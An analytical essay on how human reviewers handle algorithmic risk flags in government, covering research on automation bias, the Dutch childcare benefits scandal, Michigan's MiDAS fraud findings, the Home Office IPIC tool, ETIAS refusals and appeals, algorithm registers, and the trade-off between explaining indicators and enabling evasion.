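Averages can hide differences in how carefully reviewers treat different people. In research on public-sector decisions, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) describe one form of this, "selective adherence", in which people follow a computer's advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Gaudeul and colleagues cite this research alongside related work, including a study by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) in which front-line officials trusted an AI's recommendations if they confirmed the officials' professional judgment.

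Suppose an indicator wrongly flags 500 travellers from a minority and 500 other travellers. If officers confirm 20% of the flags for the minority and 4% of the rest, they forward 100 innocent people from the minority and 20 others. Five out of six of the innocent people they forward belong to the minority, although the indicator wrongly flagged equal numbers from both groups. The officers' overall record can still look careful, because they dismissed 88% of the wrong flags.

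There is some evidence of a similar pattern in real courts. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a 2019 study of bail in Kentucky, where judges overrode the scores of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants more often if the defendants were Black. This difference helped widen the racial gap in detention after the state introduced the scores.

Ordinary prejudice is easy to mistake for selective adherence, however. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their professionals followed the generic AI more often when it shared their preferences. But in their data, the professionals' preferences had the same influence on their choices whether they had the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI. Suppose a person has a 50% chance of picking an applicant, an AI's recommendation always adds 5 percentage points, and the person's own preference adds or subtracts 10. They would then pick the recommended applicant 65%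 of the time when they like that applicant and 45% of the time when they don't. They would seem to follow the AI selectively, even though its advice has the same effect on their choices in both cases.

Hiding the flag from officers should help if seeing it makes their prejudice worse, but it will change nothing if they are equally prejudiced without it. A unit could test this by planting pairs of files that differ only in the passenger's name and nationality, and showing the flag to half of the officers.

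### What the better reviewers had

Whether reviewers did well depended a great deal on what they knew that the algorithm didn't.

| Setting | Extra facts available to reviewers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring and lending experiment (Gaudeul and colleagues) | None beyond the generic AI's | No better earnings with AI than without |
| Bail (Angelova and colleagues) | Details of the charges, officers' notes | 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm |
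| Call screening (De-Arteaga and colleagues) | The phone call and the correct records | Screeners overruled many wrong scores |
| Team trial (Grimon and Mills) | The caller's concerns, what earlier investigations had found | Fewer injuries |

Independent information isn't enough by itself, because all the bail judges received the same kind of report and some still made worse decisions than others. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money problems, while the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted after hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, detaining more unrelated low-risk defendants. A customs officer who has just seen a large seizure might forward harmless flags for the same reason.

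The two groups of judges did not differ in years of experience. The one notable difference in background was that the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, which is a concern for passenger units that recruit from the police. The screeners in Allegheny County had more specific experience, having learned to judge calls before there was a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start after a tool arrives will do as well. An office could preserve this skill by regularly giving its staff files without a score.

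Heavy workloads make it harder to use this knowledge. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which time pressure and complex tasks increased people's reliance on a computer. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran workshops that gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective, as would an officer with 400 flags to review. The workshops were small and didn't measure accuracy.

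Reviewers also need to find out when they were wrong. The professionals in the hiring and lending study complained that they had no way to judge how their decisions turned out. A bail judge can learn that a released defendant committed a crime, but can never learn that a detained one would have been harmless. Passenger officers may hear about the people they forward, but not about the couriers they let through. From such feedback, judges learn to detain too many people, and officers could learn to forward too few. None of these studies varied feedback on its own, so its effect is a plausible guess.

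Disagreeing with a computer can also be risky for the reviewer. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compares bail cases with and without an explicit recommendation to the judge. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright suggests that the recommendation protected judges from blame if a released defendant caused trouble. By the same logic, an officer who drops a flag against the computer's advice would lack that protection.

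Public pressure can distort how reviewers use algorithmic advice. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. The judges had apparently become more cautious to protect their careers, without getting better at judging risk.

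A reviewer's disagreement with a tool may also have no effect. Catalonia uses a tool called RisCanvi to assess whether prisoners will reoffend. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) cites reports of several cases in which the evaluation team lowered a high score and gave reasons, but prosecutors still used the original score to argue against release. An agency can prevent this by passing on the reviewer's result without the original score, or at least by including a rule about which one counts.

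### Remedies that researchers have tested

The most promising remedy is to make people judge a case before they see the computer's advice. Green reports that this can improve decisions, citing an experiment by Green and Chen and another by a different group. The remedy is hard to apply to flags because an officer knows that every file in the queue was flagged. The unit would have to mix in bookings that the indicator didn't flag. Adding one for every flagged booking would double the reading, and the officer would still know that half of the files had been flagged.

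According to Green, studies found that explanations didn't help people make better use of predictions, and sometimes made people trust wrong advice more. In one experiment, people trusted an algorithm more when given an explanation, even one that had nothing to do with how it worked. The professionals in Italy and Germany saw the weight of every feature and still followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one.

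The Allegheny screeners saw only a number. De-Arteaga and colleagues think an explanation might have revealed the false zeros, but might also have led screeners to think they didn't need to open the records. Reviewers still need to know which facts produced a flag, but an office shouldn't assume that knowing this will make them notice when the flag is wrong.

Training helps a little, but Green cites research in which automation bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to verify the computer's output. A reminder to "think critically" at the top of the screen is therefore unlikely to help much.

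There is less evidence about requiring reviewers to give reasons. Allegheny County required a supervisor's approval only for ignoring a very high score, and screeners still declined to investigate about a third of those calls. Among calls that score this high when recalculated, the investigation rate rose from 58% before the tool to 71% afterwards, but the county introduced the approval rule and the score together, so their effects can't be separated. Green lists written justifications and supervisor approval among the measures that researchers still need to evaluate. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite an experiment in which making people answerable to others reduced automation bias, but the bail judges' elections had no such benefit. The effect may depend on whether people have to defend their reasoning or only the outcome.

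The idea that officers should give reasons for agreeing with a flag, as well as for disagreeing, therefore rests on argument and has not been directly tested. It would be easy to test by randomly assigning officers to this rule or to one that requires reasons only for disagreement, and planting the same wrong flags in both groups.

The evidence on adding a second reviewer is indirect. In the child protection trial, the algorithm improved fairness more when larger teams used it. But the agency didn't assign workers to teams at random, so the larger teams may have differed in other ways. The team members also discussed each case, which is different from two officers reviewing a file separately. Discussion lets people share what they know, while separate reviews stop a confident colleague from settling the matter before anyone else has read the file. A unit could get both benefits by having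 officers record their own views first and then discuss the cases they disagree on.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Because of such results, Green argues that governments should stop treating human review as the main protection against bad algorithms. Green surveyed 41 policies from around the world, including laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise that people keep discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". The survey dates from 2022, when the EU's AI Act was still a proposal. The EU's data protection supervisor has since noted that people increasingly see human involvement as a necessary safeguard (EDPS, 2025).

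The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. These policies let governments use risky algorithms on condition that a person can correct them.
2. Most evidence suggests that people can't do this reliably.
3. The condition therefore makes the algorithm look safe without making it safe.
4. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer, although they chose the tool.

In Green's best example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, the commercial risk tool, in sentencing. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences. Green thinks the court should have asked whether the tool was good enough to use at all. By the same reasoning, a customs service that expects officers to dismiss 95% of an indicator's flags should first try to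 improve the indicator.

That last step is less convincing for rare offences, where a high dismissal rate may be unavoidable. For these offences, the agency should have to show that its reviewers can find the few correct flags among the wrong ones.

Green's alternative, institutional oversight, would have two stages. In the first, an agency has to justify in writing why it should use the algorithm. Some uses would be forbidden. For the others, the agency considers how much the decision depends on individual judgment and whether tests show that the algorithm is trustworthy. If people are to oversee the algorithm, the agency needs evidence that they can, first from experiments with laypeople and then with the staff who will use it, and a plan to monitor them afterwards. In the second stage, the agency publishes its report, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve the algorithm.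 Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

The Allegheny result is an obvious objection to Green's argument, since the screeners did some of what Green says people usually can't do. Green mentions it in one sentence, which is rather brief for the best field evidence on the other side, and counters it with a study in which an algorithm's errors made experts' judgments worse. The county had defended its tool by pointing to its workers' willingness to use their discretion. Green distrusts that kind of reassurance, but it was partly true in this case.

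The Allegheny screeners' success doesn't justify a law that assumes every office will do as well. They had information from the phone call, the original records and practice in working without a score. A clerk who sees only a name and a number has none of these, yet many of the policies in Green's survey would treat the two alike. The Allegheny result is evidence against the claim that people can't review algorithms, and it also supports Green's demand that each agency prove its own staff can do so.

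It also shows a practical problem with the first stage. Nobody could have learned from a laboratory experiment that injuries would fall by 21%, and De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that screeners may treat a hypothetical call differently from a real allegation of abuse. If an agency may not use a tool until it has good evidence, and the best evidence comes from using the tool, useful tools may never get past the first stage. A sensible amendment would be to approve a limited trial based on laboratory results, and regular use only if the trial succeeds.

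Passenger units would struggle with the second stage because they keep their criteria secret. They could still publish how many planted wrong flags their officers confirmed without helping travellers avoid being flagged. An independent body with access to the criteria could examine the rest.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) proposes a different division of responsibility for systems already in use, with real-time, systemic and compliance layers of oversight. In its example, an AI assesses job applicants from transcribed speech, and the transcription makes more errors for some applicants than for others. The real-time overseer can ignore the AI and assess the applicant independently. The systemic overseers can stop the AI's assessments altogether, and the compliance overseers can also suggest how to make them fairer. The proposal is untested, but it addresses a problem that even the Allegheny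 screeners had, which is that overruling wrong scores would not have stopped the software from producing more.

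## What a flag may trigger, and what happened when it triggered too much

Overruling a wrong flag protects the person flagged only if the review comes before the harm. In the Netherlands, a benefits office planned to withhold money from people because of a risk score, before anyone had proved wrongdoing. In Michigan, a computer system issued fraud findings without human review. At the UK Home Office, officials reportedly had to give reasons only when they rejected the computer's result.

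### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit as an advance, and the benefits office, Dienst Toeslagen, works out the final amount later. In April 2013, television programmes reported that people from Bulgaria were defrauding the benefits system. The office, which was already developing a risk model, then hurried to finish it with the consultancy Deloitte. On 10 May, 19 days after the broadcasts, the responsible state secretary told parliament that the model was in use and promised that people with high scores would no longer get an advance. A parliamentary inquiry reconstructed these events in its 2024 report, available from Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's publications site.

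Under that promise, a score was enough to stop the payments. A parent would have to pay the nursery herself until an official had dealt with her file, even if it contained no mistake.

The Dutch Tax Service's model learned which signals pointed to error or fraud, and it gave people with low incomes higher scores, according to NL Times' *People with low incomes under extra scrutiny at Tax Service* (2021). Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) describes it as a self-learning system that adapted without meaningful human oversight. Officials had to check flagged applications by hand, but nobody told them why a score was high. They did not know whether to look at the hours of childcare or the parent's income, and they could not see that the reason for the score was a bad one.

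Not having Dutch nationality raised a person's risk score, although the benefit didn't require it. The "age" of a person's citizen service number could also raise the score. The number shows when the government issued it, and if that year differs from the year of birth, the holder probably immigrated, so the indicator was a proxy for a migration background. The inquiry also found that nobody had tested beforehand whether the indicators predicted fraud.

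The office had a second way of choosing files for manual checks, hot/hor, which reinforced the model. In its top group, 82% of families had an income under €20,000, compared with 7% of the others, and 21% lacked Dutch nationality, compared with 4.5%. The government later said this was partly because low-income families receive the largest benefits, though it couldn't rule out bias. Large payments are a fair reason for a check, but the office could have selected files by payment size. The government's explanation also doesn't justify counting nationality.

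Staff also used the scores in other investigations, to supplement tips from the police and health services. A score contained no new fact about whether the parent had cheated, though a weak tip and a high score can look like two pieces of evidence. In 2018 officials agreed to turn the scores into two indicators for SyRI, a separate government system for detecting fraud. A reviewer there would have been even less able to find out what the scores were based on.

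Bouwmeester (2023), in *System failure in the digital welfare state*, gives an estimate of 26,000 benefit recipients whom the tax authority wrongly treated as deliberate frauds, under a policy based on a risk-detection algorithm. The model was only part of the cause. The authority's anti-fraud team used the scores to supplement its cases but not to select them, and the repayment rules also did great damage. Until the highest administrative court changed its position in October 2019, a parent who couldn't prove that she had paid the last €300 of her own share might have to repay her entire €12,000 benefit (the amounts are invented). Even a correct flag could therefore ruin a family over a small mistake, and better reviewers alone would not have prevented that.

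The inquiry compares the model with two risk scans at UWV, the Dutch agency that pays unemployment benefits. UWV tested its indicators during development. It then gave its checking team the flagged claimants plus a further 30% chosen at random, without telling the team which were which. Only staff who needed to examine a case received the scores, and someone had to check for an actual violation before the agency took any decision with legal effects. Despite these safeguards, one of the scans used location data that UWV had collected illegally with tracking cookies. UWV stopped that scan in early 2023 and decided to re-examine the closed cases.

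### Repairing the damage

The benefits office stopped using its model in 2019, according to the inquiry, or in July 2020, according to a government letter in Officiële bekendmakingen (2021). The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, imposed fines totalling €2.75 million in its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), partly because the model used nationality. In February 2024 the inquiry warned that the same thing could happen again unless officials changed how they regarded people's constitutional rights, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

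Compensation is still unfinished. The government had completed nearly all the individual assessments by early 2026, according to 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026). But many parents are entitled to more than the standard payment, and the foundation that handles many of the claims for additional compensation was settling about 300 a month in September. It needs to settle at least 675 a month to finish by the end of 2027, the government's target, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026).

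The compensation scheme also paid parents who were not victims. The newspaper NRC found that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 of them and paid each €30,000 or more, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). That comes to at least €600 million. The ministry won't ask for the money back, which seems right, since these parents would otherwise face another sudden demand from the state. But the mistake delayed help for the real victims, and senior officials had ignored internal warnings about it.

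Money can't repair all the harm to families. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) describes a couple whose daughters, aged 12 and 13, had only recently come home from foster care. It reported in September that the government would not, for now, re-examine the files of all the affected families' children who had gone into care, despite having promised to. Without that review, it is hard to say how often the benefit debts contributed to a child's removal. On 25 November a court in The Hague published a ruling that the State is liable for harm suffered by one affected parent's children. Members of parliament have asked the government about the ruling (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

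### Fraud findings without a reviewer in Michigan

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a system called MiDAS, which compared unemployment claims with employers' records. Employers reported pay by the quarter, while claimants reported it by the week. To compare the two figures, the system could spread a quarter's pay evenly over its 13 weeks.

Suppose a man earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, then loses his job and claims benefits for the other eight. Spread evenly over the quarter, his pay comes to $500 a week, even in the eight weeks for which he truthfully reported no earnings. Comparing that average with his weekly reports makes him look like a fraud, although all the records are correct.

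The system then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account that people had stopped checking once they found work. If the claimant didn't reply within ten days, the system could automatically issue a fraud finding. Not replying is very poor evidence of fraud in these circumstances. If one in ten people with a mismatch has committed fraud, and 70% of the guilty and 60% of the innocent fail to reply, then 7 guilty and 54 innocent people out of every 100 won't reply. The probability of fraud among them is about 11%, hardly more than the 10% among everyone with a mismatch.

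The agency could demand the benefits back, add a penalty of four times that amount, and take the money from wages and tax refunds. Someone accused of wrongly receiving $1,000 could owe $5,000 before interest.

The agency later checked 22,427 of the automatic findings and concluded that 93% were wrong. A larger review in 2017 is quoted less often but is more informative because it also covered findings in which staff had taken part.

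| Who made the fraud finding | Findings reviewed | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Human involvement may have prevented many errors, but the table can't prove it, because the staff may have received different kinds of cases. People were also involved in nearly 10,000 wrong findings. Some of the claimants may still have received too much money by mistake, since an overpayment isn't necessarily fraud.

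The state argued that claimants couldn't sue it for damages. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that they could, if the agency had taken their property without fair notice and a chance to respond. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement that October, seven years after the automatic findings had ended.

Australia's Robodebt scheme made much the same averaging mistake between 2015 and 2019. It spread people's yearly income evenly over fortnights and demanded repayment of benefits they had often been entitled to. The scheme used a crude fixed rule and no machine learning, so banning self-learning systems would not have stopped it.

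### Reasons only for disagreeing at the Home Office

The Home Office tool Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) recommends which people immigration officials should deal with and what action to consider. In November 2024 the Guardian reported on documents that the campaign group Privacy International had obtained through freedom-of-information requests. According to the report, officials had to give a written explanation for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one.

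The Home Office replied that IPIC follows fixed rules and doesn't use machine learning, and that a person reviews every recommendation. Even if that is all true, an official with a long queue can finish sooner by agreeing with the recommendation, and a written rejection gives a supervisor something to criticise. If the person affected later challenges the decision, the file may contain no reason for it.

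There is a case for making people justify their disagreement with a good tool. Most of the bail judges in the earlier study made worse decisions when they overrode the algorithm, so discouraging overrides a little might have helped them. An authority relying on this argument first has to show that its tool is better than its staff. It also has to show that the extra work discourages bad overrides more than good ones, which is far from obvious.

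The evidence of harm is much weaker here than in the Dutch and Michigan cases. The documents show how the form worked, but not how many people officials wrongly pursued because of it. Privacy International complained to the UK's data protection regulator in 2025.

### Limits that would have broken the chain

Five limits on consequences would have made a difference in these cases.

| Limit | What it would have changed |
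|---|---|
| No adverse step on a flag alone | Dutch parents with high scores would have kept their advances during the check |
| Independent evidence first | Michigan would have asked employers for weekly pay records |
| The authority bears the burden of proof | An unanswered questionnaire could not have become a fraud finding |
| Reversible steps before irreversible ones | Dutch parents could have supplied a missing receipt before any demand for a year's benefit |
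| Equal effort to agree or disagree | Home Office officials would have had to give reasons for accepting a recommendation too |

The first limit works only if "adverse step" includes delay. Officials may see suspending a payment as neutral because they can pay it later. Suppose an office flags 1,000 families, and 200 of their claims contain errors worth €2,000 each. If the office suspends payments of €800 a month for three months, it withholds €1.92 million from the 800 families whose claims are correct while trying to prevent errors worth €400,000. The office will eventually pay these families what it withheld, but by then some may have lost their nursery place or their job.

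The authority's worry is reasonable, because a fraudster who collects an advance and disappears will never repay it. That risk justifies a short delay before a new claimant's first payment, while someone confirms the address and bank account, but not stopping payments to a family that has lived at the same address for years. Any emergency suspension should end automatically after a few days unless an official has found evidence to extend it.

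Selection for a check is also arguably an adverse step in itself. In 2024 the Dutch state's lawyer thought it likely that automated selection could significantly affect a person within the meaning of Article 22 of the GDPR, but warned that there was little case law, according to a letter to the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate. At the government's request, the data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, gave further guidance in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024). The government has continued to defend partly automated selection as a way for agencies to find the files that need attention, according to its answer to questions in the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house. Both positions are reasonable for different kinds of check, because a check that delays a claimant's rent money affects them far more than a brief look at their file.

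The burden of proof is harder to assign in benefit cases than in criminal ones. A welfare office can't know what a claimant earns unless someone tells it, so it may fairly ask her for a payslip. If she refuses, the office may have grounds to stop future payments. But a missing payslip doesn't show that she lied, and the office should have to prove that she did before it finds fraud. Michigan treated a failure to answer as enough both to stop payments and to find fraud.

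Reversibility also depends on whose position officials consider. An agency that takes a tax refund can send the money back with interest, but that may not undo the harm to someone who needed the refund to keep a flat. The agency should therefore ask for a document first, then correct future payments, collect a disputed debt only after the claimant has had a chance to appeal, and impose penalties last. This order delays the recovery of some money from people who cheated, but the agency can bear a delay far more easily than most claimants can.

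### Notice and reasons

Limits of this kind can fail without anyone outside the authority noticing, so a person also needs to know that a decision has affected her and why. Under paragraphs 210 and 211 of the passenger judgment, a passenger must be able to understand how the criteria work, but the authorities needn't show her the criteria unless she goes to court. The Court of Justice of the European Union based this on earlier cases about people whom a member state had refused a visa or entry. In the entry case, *ZZ*, it had held that a person must learn at least the essence of the grounds for refusal, even when security prevents full disclosure.

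Before any lawsuit, the woman flying to the funeral might get a letter explaining that the unit compares how people book and pay with the habits of known couriers, and that an officer then looks for other grounds. The letter wouldn't mention late purchases or cash, but she could use it to decide whether to sue. If she sued, the judge would see the rule.

Her main difficulty is that she may not know about the flag, in which case she has no reason to ask for an explanation. Customs officers who search her bag needn't mention it, and she may think they chose her at random. Paragraph 212 helps a little, because the unit's data protection officer must have access to the criteria and the national supervisory authority may inspect them, whether or not any passenger complains. A unit could also tell searched passengers that a flag had contributed to the search, once this could no longer harm an investigation.

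The Austrian credit case (C-203/22) shows how much an explanation may have to contain. A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit too low. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. For example, the woman flagged by the points system described earlier, who scored 9 against a threshold of 8, could be told that she would have scored 4 if she had paid by card.

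Dun & Bradstreet also relied on trade secrecy. The Court held that a company may claim it, but must then give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. That body, not the company, weighs the secret against the customer's rights and decides how much she may see.

That ruling concerns automated decisions, so an office may try to avoid it by pointing to an official's signature. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act would still give people a right to an explanation when an organisation makes a significant decision about them based on a high-risk AI system's output, even if a person made the final decision. The organisation must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A welfare office, for instance, would have to disclose that an official opened the file because of a risk score, and say what she found.

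But Article 86 has large gaps. It covers decisions, so someone whom an officer investigates and then clears may have no claim. It doesn't cover fixed rules that people wrote, so it would exclude a scheme like Robodebt. Other laws can also restrict it. The EU has postponed until December 2027 the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so people probably can't make much use of Article 86 before then.

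### Appealing against an ETIAS refusal

Refused applicants under ETIAS, the planned EU travel authorisation, will have more rights than many flagged air passengers, because they will at least know they were refused. National officials may never refuse someone automatically because of a hit against a risk indicator. *Notification on the issue or refusal of a travel authorisation* (2020) requires that a refused applicant immediately receive an email naming the responsible national unit and stating the grounds.

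The software enforces part of this. According to the rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the refusal form has a compulsory field for the relevant facts and reasoning, and the system doesn't produce the form until someone fills it in. The extra work therefore falls on the official who wants to refuse, the reverse of the Home Office arrangement. That makes sense when a mistake would harm the applicant, though a hurried official might approve a few people who deserved a closer look.

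But an official can fill in the text box without explaining the decision. Suppose an indicator flags a 26-year-old construction worker, and the official writes that "the applicant presents an illegal immigration risk following an assessment of all available information". The man learns nothing from this. If the official instead writes that the man gave no address for a three-month stay and didn't answer a request for one, the man can send the address or show that the request never arrived. Csatlós (2024), in *Prospective implementation of ai for enhancing European (in)security*, similarly argues that general descriptions of the system can't explain an individual refusal, and that giving adequate reasons would require revealing some of the data linked to profiling.

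The ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board issued a note on these problems in November 2025. *Protecting Applicants' Rights Ahead of ETIAS Launch* (Riehle, 2025) summarises the note as covering clear reasons, access to files, and transparency when a decision relies on sensitive data or algorithmic profiling. The Board only advises, so national authorities will decide how much of this applicants receive.

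*Regulation (EU) 2018/1240 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) lets an applicant appeal only in the country that refused him and under its national law. A builder from Detroit might therefore need a lawyer in Lisbon to appeal a refusal that affects a two-week holiday. Karaiskou and Vavoula, in *Extrajudicial and Judicial Remedies in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, argue that the remedies may look complete in law but prove insufficient in practice, partly because people outside the EU will struggle to get information and specialised legal help. Officials shouldn't take a low number of appeals as a sign that the refusals were correct.

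Applying again will usually be easier. Under the same regulation, an earlier refusal must not automatically lead to another, and officials must assess the new application on all the available information. This is a valuable protection against one wrong flag affecting someone's applications for years, but it won't help much if the applicant still matches the indicator and doesn't know what to correct.

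### What algorithm registers leave out

Some governments publish registers of the algorithms they use, such as the Dutch one that described Amsterdam's Smart Check. Journalists and campaigners can use them to find out about a system before it harms anyone.

*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examined a Dutch city's register entry for Avola, a tool that applies written benefit rules and helps caseworkers decide who is eligible. The entry listed the data, the caseworkers' role, the complaints procedure and the legal basis. The researchers and eight people from the city, civil society groups and ombudsmen's offices mapped how the system worked in practice. The participants identified hazards that the register alone would not have shown, including a decline in the system's performance and people's inability to contest wrong decisions. The study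 shows that the entry was incomplete, although eight participants are too few to establish how common such problems are.

Registers also have an unclear audience. Auditors in Rotterdam concluded that nobody had decided whom the city's register was meant to inform. The entries may be too technical for residents but not detailed enough for experts. De Troya and colleagues therefore discuss writing for intermediaries, such as ombudsmen and regulators, who can act on behalf of the people affected. They also cite research suggesting that registers have a "disciplinary effect", because to fill in an entry, an office must at least find out which algorithms it uses and what their risks are.

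A useful entry for the Dutch childcare model would have included what officials could see when they checked flagged applications, what happened to parents' money in the meantime, and how many flags turned out to be right. Without those details, the entry could still have truthfully stated that an official checked every flagged application by hand, which would have reassured most readers. Even a perfect entry describes the system in general, so it can't replace a letter to the person whose payment has stopped.

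### Whether explanations help people evade detection

Authorities often object that if they explain their indicators, offenders will avoid them. The Home Office withheld information about IPIC on the grounds that it could help people get round immigration controls. The Dutch state made a similar argument for keeping SyRI's risk model secret. But in February 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI, partly because outsiders could not check how the system reached its results.

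The objection is sound for some indicators. The earlier rule on late cash purchases flagged 20 couriers and about 200,000 innocent travellers at one airport. If the authorities published it and half of those couriers switched to cards, the rule would flag 10 couriers, and its precision would fall from one in 10,000 to one in 20,000.

Publishing a risk indicator helps people evade it only if they can easily change the feature it uses. Applicants can't change their age to avoid an ETIAS indicator, and they are unlikely to move to another city just for a holiday. The risk of evasion is therefore a weak reason to hide indicators based on age or nationality, which are also the ones most likely to discriminate. Applicants might lie about their occupation, but officials can ask for proof.

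In benefit cases, the authority may even want people to "evade" a flag by fixing what caused it. If an office tells a parent that it flagged her because a receipt is missing, she can send it. A dishonest parent might forge one, but the office can check it with the nursery. Keeping the reason secret mainly stops honest people from correcting mistakes.

Keeping the criteria secret may also protect less than authorities expect. In 2002 two MIT students, Samidh Chakrabarti and Aaron Strauss, pointed out that a terrorist group could send its members on harmless flights and see which ones airport staff picked for extra checks. It could then use the members who were never picked, without needing to know the criteria. Random searches make this test less reliable, since a member who wasn't picked before may still be searched next time.

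The authority also has choices between publishing everything and explaining nothing. It can tell a person which facts about her counted without revealing the weights or the threshold. It can show the full criteria to a judge or regulator in private, and publish them once it stops using them. Some risk remains, because a courier who receives an explanation can pass it on. Where an explanation would endanger an investigation, the authority may have to delay it, but it should then also hold back any serious consequence based on the secret indicator.
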